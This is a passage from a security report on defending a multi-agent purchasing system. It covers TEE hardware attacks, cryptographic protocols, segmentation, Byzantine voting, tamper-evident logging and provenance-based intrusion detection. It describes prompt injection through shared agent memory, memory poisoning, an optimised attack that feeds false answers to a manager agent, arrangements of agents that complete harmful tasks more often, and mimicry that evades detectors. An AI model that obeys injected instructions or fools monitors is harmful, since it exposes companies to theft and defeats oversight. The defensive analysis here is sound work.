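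Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks outside the scope of their products' security guarantees. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel restated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. In response to Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. DDRop later forged attestation even in that mode, but the mode prevented it from enabling debugging in another customer's virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, updates cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

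The companies stated these limits before the attacks, but cloud services sell TEEs as protection from the provider itself, whose staff have physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access. A state-backed attacker may be able to arrange either, so the low price of the equipment matters less than who can get into the data centre.

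### Attacks by the host alone

In 2026, researchers disclosed four attacks on AMD servers that needed no physical access. StackWarp let an attacker on the host run code inside a protected virtual machine, The Hacker News reported in January (*New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). Fabricked gave a malicious host full access to a virtual machine's memory and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*).

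The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks that followed in November. When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. Mior diverts some of these entries to a graphics card, so part of the real table stays empty and the host can rewrite the protections. The researchers used Mior to read and change a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine report a harmless one's measurement. Skyfall makes a virtual machine fail to start and reads data left in the processor, which in one test included a disk-encryption key.

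AMD does promise protection against a malicious host, so it issues fixes for these attacks. It listed firmware and microcode (low-level software inside the processor) dated 12 August for Mior and Skyfall, but planned to send server makers the full platform updates only in November and December. The purchasing company's key service can withhold the contract key until the server reports the fixed version.

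TEEs are still worth using against a host attacker, who could otherwise read the contracts with just an administrator's password. With a TEE, the attacker also needs a processor flaw that the provider hasn't fixed, or physical access to the data centre. This would stop many dishonest administrators and criminals, but an APT may have both.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several participants compute a result from their combined data without showing one another their own inputs. Suppose the purchasing company and two other manufacturers, B and C, want to ask for a joint discount on steel. They need 60, 45 and 80 tonnes, and each wants to keep its own figure private.

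Each company splits its figure into three shares between 0 and 999. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum of all three give the figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

| Figure to hide | Purchasing company's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing company: 60 | 217 | 905 | 938 |
| B: 45 | 530 | 88 | 427 |
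| C: 80 | 664 | 391 | 25 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 411 | 384 | 390 |

The companies announce only the numbers in the bottom row. These add up to 1,185, whose last three digits give the correct total, 185 tonnes. B has seen the share 905 from the purchasing company, but 905 was equally likely whatever the company's figure was.

If B and C cooperate, they can still subtract their combined 125 tonnes from the total and learn that the purchasing company needs 60. With only two participants, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own. The protocol also can't stop a company from entering a false figure.

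A single company can use the same method to divide a secret between two cloud providers, so that a host attacker at one of them sees only random numbers. The servers would need to refresh the shares regularly, in case the attacker takes over one provider and later the other.

Adding shared numbers is easy, but multiplying two of them, x and y, requires extra messages. In a common method, the participants already hold shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c = ab. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which give nothing away because a and b are random. They can then compute shares of xy from

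xy = c + db + ea + de

A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. Its other operations, such as comparisons and exponentials, can each take several rounds of messages. If one token needed 1,000 rounds of 20 milliseconds each, the participants would wait 20 seconds for it, and a 500-token answer would take almost three hours.

Secure multi-party computation is now practical for simple calculations. In 2008, Danish farmers used it to trade contracts for growing sugar beet without showing their bids to any single organisation. The purchasing company could use it for joint orders or price comparisons, but running its agents this way would make little sense.

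### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate with encrypted data without having the key. In one version, the Paillier system, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

Enc(60) × Enc(45) → Enc(105)

A cloud server could use this to add up the company's orders without learning any of them. In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to build fully homomorphic encryption, which allows both addition and multiplication. In principle, these two operations are enough for any calculation, including a language model's.

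In homomorphic encryption, each encrypted number contains random noise, which grows with every operation until decryption fails. Long calculations therefore need a slow procedure to reduce the noise. Many systems also have to approximate exponentials and comparisons with chains of additions and multiplications. Short, fixed tasks are much more practical. For example, Apple uses homomorphic encryption so that an iPhone can look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server.

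Homomorphic encryption fits an agent's loop poorly, even if speed doesn't matter. The model's tool calls would come out encrypted, so a machine with the key would have to decrypt each call, run the tool and encrypt the result for the model's next step. An attacker who controls that machine can read everything. The server running the model can't read the data, but an attacker who controls it can run a different calculation, and the company can't detect this with homomorphic encryption alone.

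### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a server ran the right model without revealing the model's weights. The owner first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, W. With each answer y to a prompt x, the server sends a proof that

y = f(W, x)

where f is the model's calculation. A customer can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing W. If a host attacker replaced the model with a tampered copy, the server could not produce a valid proof. But the proof would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the owner published the fingerprint.

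These proofs don't hide the contracts from the server, which needs the prompt to produce an answer. They also have to cover the random numbers a model uses to choose its words. Otherwise, a dishonest host could generate 100 answers, each with a valid proof, and send the one that suits it.

Checking a proof can be quick, but producing one takes far more work than running the model, because the prover must express the model's billions of operations as equations and prove that they all hold. Proofs are more practical for small models and simple claims, such as that a secret number is below a limit. For the outputs of large models, attestation takes much less computation, but the company then has to trust the processor and its maker.

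### Sealed bids between two agents

Suppose the manager agent can pay at most €60,000 for some steel, and the supplier's agent can accept no less than €54,000. So that neither has to name its limit first, they can use a commitment, which lets each agent fix a value now and reveal it later.

1. The manager agent picks a long random number r and sends the hash H(company name, 60,000, r). The supplier's agent does the same with its own name, limit and random number.
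2. Once both hashes have arrived, each agent sends its limit and random number.
3. Each agent recomputes the other's hash and checks that it matches.

Neither agent can change its limit after seeing the other's, because it would need to find a second input with the same hash. Without the random number, the supplier's agent could hash every whole-euro price up to €100,000 and quickly find the match. The company name stops one agent from copying the other's commitment and presenting it as its own.

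The supplier's agent could still read the manager agent's limit in step 2 and then refuse to send its own, so the companies may want to require a deposit that a company loses if its agent refuses. The exchange also reveals both limits even if no deal is possible. Conditional disclosure avoids this by revealing information only when an agreed condition holds. The agents could use secure multi-party computation to compare their limits, and learn the price only if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's.

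The pricing rule can undo this protection. If the price is the midpoint, €57,000, the manager agent can calculate 2 × 57,000 − 60,000 and learn that the supplier would have accepted €54,000. An agent that can repeat the comparison with different limits can also find the other agent's limit by halving the range each time. The companies should therefore allow only one comparison per order.

These protocols need fixed inputs and a calculation that both sides have agreed in advance. In most negotiations, however, agents may discuss quality, delivery and penalties in ordinary language, and new terms can come up at any point. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that autonomous agents, especially those that talk in free-form language, fall outside the threat models of secure multi-party computation. Even if a protocol hides the manager agent's limit perfectly, the supplier's agent could still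 persuade the manager agent to mention it in conversation.

Both agents could instead send their terms to a model in a TEE that reports only whether a deal is possible. The agents could then write their terms in free text, but either side could try to inject instructions into the model. It is safer to settle the price through the protocol and use an agent that doesn't know the limit to discuss everything else.

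### Injected instructions and hidden intruders

Suppose the manager agent runs in a flawless TEE, and an attacker has planted a note in the shared memory with instructions to send the contracts to an outside address. The agent's software hasn't changed, so its measurement is correct and the key service releases the contract key. If the model follows the note and the agent has a tool that can send the data, the TEE won't stop the theft and will keep the host from interfering with it. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the right model read the note and produced the tool call. Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption would also process a false supplier record accurately, without detecting that it was false.

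Encryption can also make the intruder harder to find. Some security tools run on the host and scan the memory of virtual machines for malicious software. If the coding agent installs a tampered package inside a TEE, those tools can read only encrypted memory. Similarly, a gateway can't check the contents of messages between agents if it can't decrypt them. Attackers can also rent their own TEEs and keep their tools where the cloud provider can't inspect them.

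The company therefore needs to include its own monitoring in the software image before measuring it. Turning on debugging later would let its security tools read the virtual machine's memory from the host, but an attacker on the host could then read the contracts too.

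## Segmentation, redundancy and voting among agents

A trusted execution environment can keep a host attacker out of an agent's memory, but it does not protect against an agent that an attacker already controls. Segmentation and redundancy can limit the harm from such an agent. Segmentation divides the system into zones, so that an attacker who controls one agent can reach less of the rest. Redundancy gives the same job to several agents or machines, so that the result stays correct even if an attacker controls some of them.

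The purchasing company needs both segmentation and redundancy. Segmentation can stop an attacker from using the web researcher to look for contracts, but not from using it to report a false steel price, because reporting prices is the web researcher's job. The company would notice the false price only if it also got the price from another source.

### The purchasing system in zones

In the simplest version of the purchasing system, each of the five agents can message the other four, which makes 20 one-way channels. All five also read and write one shared memory. An attacker who controls the web researcher can therefore message the other four agents directly and change the supplier records they rely on.

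The company could instead put each agent in its own zone. If the mail reader and the web researcher shared a zone because both read what strangers write, an attacker who took over one could easily reach the other. With five zones, the company needs only seven channels. The manager agent sends requests to the mail reader, the web researcher and the coding agent, and each of them replies. The manager agent also sends approved orders to the payments agent. On each channel, ordinary software checks the sender and the message's format. Each agent keeps its own notes, and the supplier register moves to the payment program.

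| What an attacker who controls the web researcher can reach | Fully connected | In zones |
|---|---|---|
| Agents it can message | Four | One, the manager agent |
| Contents of a message | Any text | A supplier number, product code, price and delivery date |
| Other agents that read its notes | Four | None |
| Supplier records | Can read and change all of them | None |
| Other agents' notes on past orders | Can read and change all of them | None |
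| Channels between it and the payments agent | One | Two, with a check on each |

The attacker can still report false prices and learn what the manager agent wants to buy. The manager agent has also become a hub, and an attacker who controls it can read the contracts and message all four other agents. The payment program therefore still has to check the manager agent's orders.

Zones also make the agents less flexible. If the mail reader learns that a supplier is closing, it can't warn the web researcher directly, and it can warn the manager agent only if the form has a field for this. An attacker who controls a server can ignore the boundaries between zones on it, so the payment zone, at least, needs its own machine and administrator.

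### Zero trust and the government guidance

Many company networks used to have a strong outer boundary and few checks inside it. Similarly, the steel fraud worked because the payments agent accepted whatever came from the company's own agents and memory. Software in a zero-trust design checks which agent is making each request and whether that agent may take that action now, even if the request comes from inside the network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe zero trust as part of a wider change in security, from removing malicious software after an attack to denying access by default.

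Guidance on agentic AI by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommends that a central service, the policy decision point, check identity and permission for every request while the system runs. The guidance illustrates the danger of checking only once with a fictional company that uses an agent for customer support and gives an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on old permission decisions, and poor segmentation lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

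The agencies also recommend separate agents for separate functions, strict controls on each handoff, and distinct domains for high-risk agents. They say redundant agents should check one another's outputs. Several agents should approve moderate-stakes actions, and both several agents and a person should approve high-stakes ones. The guidance doesn't specify how many agents a company needs or how different they should be.

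The guidance's most restrictive advice is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed it would not let agents read confidential contracts or pay suppliers. The recommendations are supported by scenarios and the agencies' experience, so they are better evidence of what experienced defenders worry about than of how well each measure works.

Like signatures and tokens, zero trust doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending false information within its permissions. The policy decision point also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who controls it can approve any request.

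### Topology, roles and shared memory

Dividing the work also changes how much each agent knows, which affects whether it notices that something is wrong. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* measured this by giving harmful requests to 13 arrangements of agents. In a star arrangement, a planner directs specialists that cannot contact one another. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and in a mesh, all agents communicate as equals. The table shows how often agents running on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

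| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star layout was the riskiest for browsing but the safest group layout for coding. The desktop results are less certain because the gap between the single agent and the chain comes from five tasks.

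The division of roles also affected how many harmful tasks the agents completed. In the browser tests, a planner with one general assistant completed 5% of them, but a planner with two specialists completed 38%, or 3.8 times as many as a single agent. The two-specialist group was also slightly better than the single agent at ordinary tasks (95.2% against 92.9%), so a company that tested only ordinary tasks would not have detected the added risk.

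The researchers think specialists miss the harm because each one receives only a small instruction, such as clicking a button, while every agent in the mesh can see the whole goal. In the coding chain, the work passed from design to coding, review and testing, as in an ordinary software team. They suggest this made harmful requests look like legitimate specifications. The chain refused 8.1% of them at the planning stage, while a single agent refused 84.4%.

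In tests of the star and the mesh in all three environments, letting agents see one another's history did not reliably reduce harmful completions. The rate fell consistently only in the coding mesh, from 20.6% to 15.0%. It rose in the coding star and the desktop mesh, and showed no clear trend in the other three cases.

The choice of model could matter more than how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement, while Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% when it worked alone to 40% with two specialist agents.

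These tests suggest a drawback of segmentation, although they cover misuse by users and don't measure how well zones contain an intruder. A payments agent that receives an order without any context is unlikely to recognise that the order is part of a fraud. The checks at the crossings between zones therefore have to work even if no agent notices anything. Giving the payments agent the invoice along with the order also helps, because the agent can then compare the two.

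### Byzantine agreement

Redundancy can protect the company's records as well as its agents' answers. The company could keep copies of the supplier register on several servers with different administrators, so that a host attacker on one server cannot change the register alone. But the attacker can make that server give different answers to different peers, which is worse than switching it off. This is called a Byzantine fault. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how generals can agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors.

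In their version of the problem, one participant sends a value to the others, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

- All honest receivers settle on the same value.
- If the sender is honest, they settle on the value it sent.

Three servers cannot guarantee agreement if one is dishonest. Suppose server A is dishonest and tells B to accept a supplier's new account number but tells C to keep the old one. When B and C exchange what they were told, C reports that A said to keep the old number. B would hear the same if A were honest and C were lying, and then B would have to follow A and accept the new number. B cannot tell the two cases apart, so it has to accept the new number here too. By the same reasoning, C has to keep the old one, so the two honest servers record different account numbers.

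Adding a fourth server, D, solves the problem. B, C and D share what A sent them, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If A sent false information, they all have the same three reports and reach the same result. If C sends false reports instead, B and D each still have two true reports out of three.

In general, n participants can tolerate f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Seven participants can therefore tolerate two faulty ones, and ten can tolerate three. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, give the example of three malicious agents among seven, where the guarantee no longer applies. Roughly, the rule holds because f of the n participants may stay silent, so the rest have to decide from n − f reports, of which up to f may be false. The honest reports outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than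 f, which means n must be greater than 3f.

The proof that a system needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that receivers know who sent each one, and that they can tell when a message is missing. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that unforgeable signatures remove this limit under the same conditions, because a faulty participant can no longer misreport what another participant signed. On a real network, where a slow server looks the same as a silent one, systems generally need 3f + 1 participants even with signatures.

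Voting also requires control over who counts as a participant, because an attacker who can register new agents can add votes. Yang and colleagues point out that in systems where agents can create other agents, the share of malicious ones can change during a task. A patient attacker could also take over one server after another, so the limit on f is realistic only if the company renews its servers faster than the attacker can compromise them.

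Byzantine agreement suits servers that store records, because honest servers given the same request should produce exactly the same result. The purchasing company could therefore use it for the supplier register and the list of cancelled tokens. It would be slow, as Laws and colleagues found when they spread SAGA's Provider over several machines, but a supplier's bank details seldom change. Byzantine agreement is less suited to language models, because honest models often answer the same question in different words. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the threat models used in research on Byzantine agreement and secure multi-party computation do not cover autonomous agents.

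### Agreement is not truth

A protocol can guarantee that four servers store the same account number, but not that the account belongs to the steel supplier. If an honest employee believes a forged letter and enters the thief's account number, every server will store it and both conditions for agreement will hold.

Agents can agree on a falsehood in the same way. Five agents that all read the forged price list might all report the new account, and the manager agent could mistake one forgery for five confirmations. Yang and colleagues warn that agents that share a model, prompt or source may not be independent even without secret coordination, so their agreement may overstate the evidence. They also cite research in which individually true statements led a group to a false conclusion, so checking each statement would have found no error.

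### Combining written answers

A manager agent that gives several agents the same task needs an aggregation rule to combine their answers into one. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how an attacker who controls a few of the agents can exploit this rule. The attacker builds a private copy of the system, in which one model writes false answers, a copy of the manager agent combines them with honest ones, and another model scores the result and suggests improvements. The attacker keeps the two highest-scoring sets of false answers, generates new versions of them, and repeats this for 15 rounds.

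Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. A group of ten agents, using a mix of six models, worked on each part of a task, and one group included two malicious agents. The five existing rules included having the manager agent summarise all the answers, choosing the answer with the highest confidence score, and removing suspected prompt injections before summarising.

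The highest attack success rate against these rules was 100%, for an attacker who could read the honest answers and knew both the rule and the manager agent's model. When the manager agent summarised the answers, an attacker with none of this information still caused a wrong answer in 61% of the news tasks, and a specific wrong answer in 49%. A more elaborate rule, in which several models score each answer, did only a little better, as the uninformed attacker still caused wrong answers in 47% to 54% of tasks, depending on the field.

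Wang and colleagues propose a rule called SecMAS, which picks the answer that is most similar to enough of the others. Software first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It measures the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If m agents answer and the company expects at most f of them to be malicious, the score of answer k is

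S(k) = the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it

The manager agent then uses the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and f = 2, each answer's score depends on its six closest neighbours. For a malicious answer, at most one of those six can also be malicious and at least five are honest, so it has to resemble the honest answers to get the highest score.

SecMAS also has a mathematical guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the true answer, the chosen answer's similarity to the true answer is more than

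1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10.2. If the honest answers are all above 0.99, the chosen answer is above about 0.90. If they are only above 0.95, the guarantee drops to about 0.49, which may allow a seriously wrong answer. The formula also requires m to be at least 2f + 2, so ten agents can tolerate at most four malicious ones.

In the tests, SecMAS did much better than this worst case. Attacks almost never succeeded, even when the attacker knew the rule and designed the answers to beat it. Success rates stayed very low with three malicious agents out of ten. Without an attack, the system's answers were about as good as with the other rules. But SecMAS became vulnerable when Wang and colleagues set f to 1 and used two malicious agents. They recommend setting f to the highest value the formula allows, since this barely affected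 the quality of the answers. However, a higher f weakens the guarantee, because C² rises to 25 for ten agents and f = 4.

The rule works only if most agents are honest and those honest agents are good at the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed where honest answers vary widely in quality. They also chose false targets that differed substantially from the truth, whereas someone stealing a payment needs to change only a few digits of an account number. Two otherwise identical reports with different account numbers would probably have very similar embeddings. The purchasing company should therefore compare account numbers and amounts exactly, and use a rule like SecMAS only for prose. The company would also have to trust the manager agent or other software to apply the rule honestly.

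### Five checkers and one shared flaw

The company might ask five agents to check each supplier's details and follow the majority. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each checker, and the risks are independent, the chance of compromising at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five checkers vote and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the attacker has about a 0.9% chance of controlling a majority, less than a tenth of the risk with a single checker. But the five checkers may all use the same model, and one well-written document could then deceive them all. Suppose such a shared flaw accounts for half of each checker's risk, so there is a 5% chance that the attacker compromises all five at once. Otherwise, each checker has a separate risk of about 5.3%, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The attacker then has about a 5.1% chance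 of controlling a majority.

| What the attacker controls | Independent risks | Half of each risk from one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five checkers | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| At least five of nine checkers | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| All five of five checkers | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Going from five checkers to nine makes the majority about ten times safer if the risks are independent, but adds almost no protection with the shared flaw. Requiring all five to agree doesn't help much either, and it lets an attacker who controls one checker block every payment. If the risks are independent, the attacker has a 41% chance of controlling at least one of the five. A shared flaw also undermines the Byzantine limit, because a single attack can make all n servers faulty.

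Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Most versions failed very rarely, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, even though the students had worked separately.

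Language models seem to have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. These were ordinary mistakes rather than successful attacks, so the 60% figure isn't a direct estimate of how often an attack would compromise both models.

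Mixing models can still help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of models among their agents from two to eight, their attack became less successful. Each added model brings another supplier that an attacker could compromise, but an attacker who gained one of five checkers this way would still need two more for a majority.

The purchasing company could gain more by varying what the checkers read. One checker could compare the new account with past payments, another could look for the change in the supplier's portal, and an employee could phone the supplier on a known number. If each checker has its own zone and votes before it learns the others' answers, a forged email to the mail reader can't reach them all through the shared memory.

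## Detecting an intruder and cutting it off

An attacker will probably get past one of the company's checks eventually, and the damage then depends partly on how long they go unnoticed. In the steel fraud, the company had 40 days between receiving the forged price list and making the payment, but it didn't catch the fraud in that time because nothing looked like an attack.

### Why a patient intruder looks ordinary

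Each agent in the steel fraud was doing its usual job. Their actions were fraudulent only in combination and took place more than five weeks apart.

*Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) describes the same problem on ordinary computers. Many detectors divide activity into windows of time, so an APT that spreads its steps over days or weeks leaves evidence in different windows. Attackers also use programs already on the machine, such as Windows' own administration tools, so their activity looks like an administrator's. An attacker who manipulates agents gets this advantage automatically, because the agents do the work with their usual tools.

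Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of the intrusions it investigates, reports a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in the previous period (Kutscher, 2026). For espionage the median was 122 days, and some intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise to attackers who hide in routers and other network-edge equipment, which usually lacks monitoring software.

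These figures describe conventional networks, and there seems to be no comparable figure for groups of agents. They also leave out undetected intrusions, so the true median is probably longer. Kutscher points out that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they cannot find out how a 400-day intrusion began. If the purchasing company deleted its logs after 30 days, the entry for the price list would be gone before the thief received any money.

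### What to record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about every action an agent takes. The entry for the payment on day 41 might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay the steel supplier, with the amount and account number |
| Policy check | Which rule ran, its version and its verdict |
| Human approval | Who approved the payment, if anyone, and what their screen showed |
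| Execution | The exact command that went to the bank |
| Effect | The bank's reply |
| Sources | Hashes of the order and the supplier record that the agent read |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's software, tools and skills |
| Delegation | The manager agent's identity and a link to the log entry for its order |

They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers from logging it.

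Messages, memory writes and memory reads need log entries too, and the reads are easier to miss. Some agents call a tool to search their memory. In other systems, the runtime selects relevant notes and inserts them into the prompt, so a log of the agent's tool calls doesn't show the read. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, compared the two designs using single agents with poisoned memories. In one set of tests with GPT-4.1, the tool log contained the read in all 80 successful attacks on agents that searched memory with a tool, and in none of the 141 on agents whose runtime inserted the notes. The purchasing company can close this gap by having the runtime log its own reads, which common logging standards already allow.

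The recorder should run outside the agents, as the kernel monitors did in Pirch and colleagues' tests, because an agent's own account of its actions may be false. Recording takes little time or storage. In measurements mostly on synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, a company whose agents produced a million events a day would need about 187 gigabytes a year, plus space for the text of the messages.

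### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If an attacker changes the log entry for the price list, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the edit, the attacker has to recompute every later hash, which takes little time if they control the log server. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and logs agents' requests on a separate machine, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. If the attacker recomputes the chain after an edit, its final hash will differ from the stored copy.

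The longer the interval between copies, the more of the log an attacker can rewrite undetected. If the company copies the hash every hour, on the hour, an attacker who takes over the log server at 2:40 can rewrite everything logged since 2:00.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the hashes on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting copy of the log, with no false alarms. They say write-once storage is enough for a company checking its own agents. A blockchain is more useful when two companies disagree about what their agents did and have not agreed in advance on whose records to trust. An auditor doesn't need the whole log to check one entry, because the hashes can form a tree in which each entry has a short path to the top. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only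 about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

A log that contains contract text is also worth stealing. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover fingerprints of the text instead of the text itself, so the company can erase old messages and still verify the chain. But investigators can't read erased messages, so the company should keep them for much longer than 90 days.

### What a perfect log can still miss

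A hash chain protects existing entries, but it can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, and an attacker who controls the recorder can write false entries that fit the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept both limits. Their system protects what it recorded before the compromise but doesn't guarantee that later entries are true.

Comparing the log with records that the agents can't write helps with both problems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery. But the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm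 has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so nobody can tell whether the agent had permission.

The purchasing company could compare its payment log with the bank's statement every day. A payment that appears only on the statement means something bypassed the recorder, and one that appears only in the log means an entry is false or the bank hasn't processed the payment yet.

Log timestamps can also be misleading. Suppose the mail reader's machine timestamps a note at 10:00:03 and the manager agent's machine timestamps a decision at 10:00:05. If each clock could be two seconds off, the timestamps don't show which came first. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only 74% had clocks within ten seconds of the correct time. A recorded link between the note and the decision is better evidence of their order, because the manager agent can't have read the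 note before it existed.

Heinzl and Nissl also examined 38 papers on detectors that use this kind of evidence. In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the stored records or excluded tampering from their scope, so those detectors may work well only until an attacker gains access to the log.

### From the payment back to the price list

FORGE uses a provenance graph to check agents' actions. The graph records which processes, agents and pieces of data influenced which others. On an ordinary computer, its nodes are things like programs and files, and its links come from requests to the operating system, such as a request to read a file (*Minos*, 2026). For an agent, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) links each tool call to the source of its values, such as the user's request or an earlier call.

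For the steel fraud, the graph needs only six events.

| Event | What happened | Events it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Day 1: the forged price list arrives by email | None inside the company |
| B | Day 1: the mail reader writes the new bank details to the shared memory | A |
| C | Day 40: an employee asks for steel | None |
| D | Day 40: the manager agent approves the order | B, C |
| E | Day 41: the payments agent looks up the account number | B |
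| F | Day 41: the payments agent sends the money | D, E |

When the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, an investigator starts at F. The account number came from E, E depended on B, and B depended on the price list. The 40 days in between don't matter, because the investigator follows these links instead of searching day by day.

The investigator can then trace forward from A to find everything else that depended on the price list. If the mail reader also used the list to update a second supplier's record, the search will find that record before anyone uses it to make a payment.

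*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines backward and forward searches in a graph that also includes agents' goals, decisions and messages to other agents. The researchers built the graph from running OpenClaw agents and used it to reconstruct four staged attacks. One attack poisoned an agent's memory in one session to affect a later session, and another spread through several agents. These case studies show that an investigator can reconstruct such attacks, but they don't measure how often the method would detect one without an investigator's help.

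A link usually means only that one event could have influenced another. If the manager agent's prompt contained 50 documents, its decision is linked to all 50, and each may link back to dozens more. Matching values between events reduces the number of links but can miss some real ones. *AGATE* (2026), a defence tested on 153 records of attacks, had trouble when agents rewrote a value before using it or reused outside text for legitimate reasons. An account number is easier to follow than a paragraph because agents have little reason to reword it.

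### How well graph-based detectors work

Investigators use provenance graphs after an alarm. Researchers have also built detectors that search the graphs for attacks. Some use rules written by experts, while others learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything else. Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from conventional computers.

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading learning-based detectors on two real attacks against customers of a large technology company. Each detector was scored on how well it ranked malicious activity above harmless activity, where 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. The average score was 61% for an attack that used the victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency and 57% for a long-running theft of information. The thief had been inside before anyone installed a detector, so the detectors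 learned some of the intrusion as normal behaviour. The purchasing company would have the same problem if it started monitoring after an attacker had written to the shared memory.

One of the five, NodLink, scored over 90% on both attacks. In the theft it found about 11 of 12 malicious processes but raised more than 1,500 false alarms. On a separate computer whose legitimate use changed every day, three of the detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless activity. The normal behavior of agents that take on new tasks daily may be just as hard for detectors to learn.

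Published scores can make detectors look more accurate than they are. The detector ThreaTrace has a precision of 93.8% under its own scoring method, which suggests that nearly all its alarms are correct. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) found that only seven of its 994 alarms on one dataset pointed to something labelled as malicious. ThreaTrace's scoring method gives credit for malicious items up to two links away from an alarm and doesn't count false alarms within two links of an attack. An alarm near the right place can still help an investigator, but *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) found that several detectors raised alarms without enough context for an investigation.

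Attackers can also make their activity resemble normal work by surrounding it with harmless actions, a technique called mimicry. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that several older detectors are highly vulnerable to mimicry, but that its own detector kept working against a published mimicry attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) tested its detector with the same method and reports only a modest drop in performance. Both tests reused an attack designed for earlier detectors, so an APT that studied the new ones might do better.

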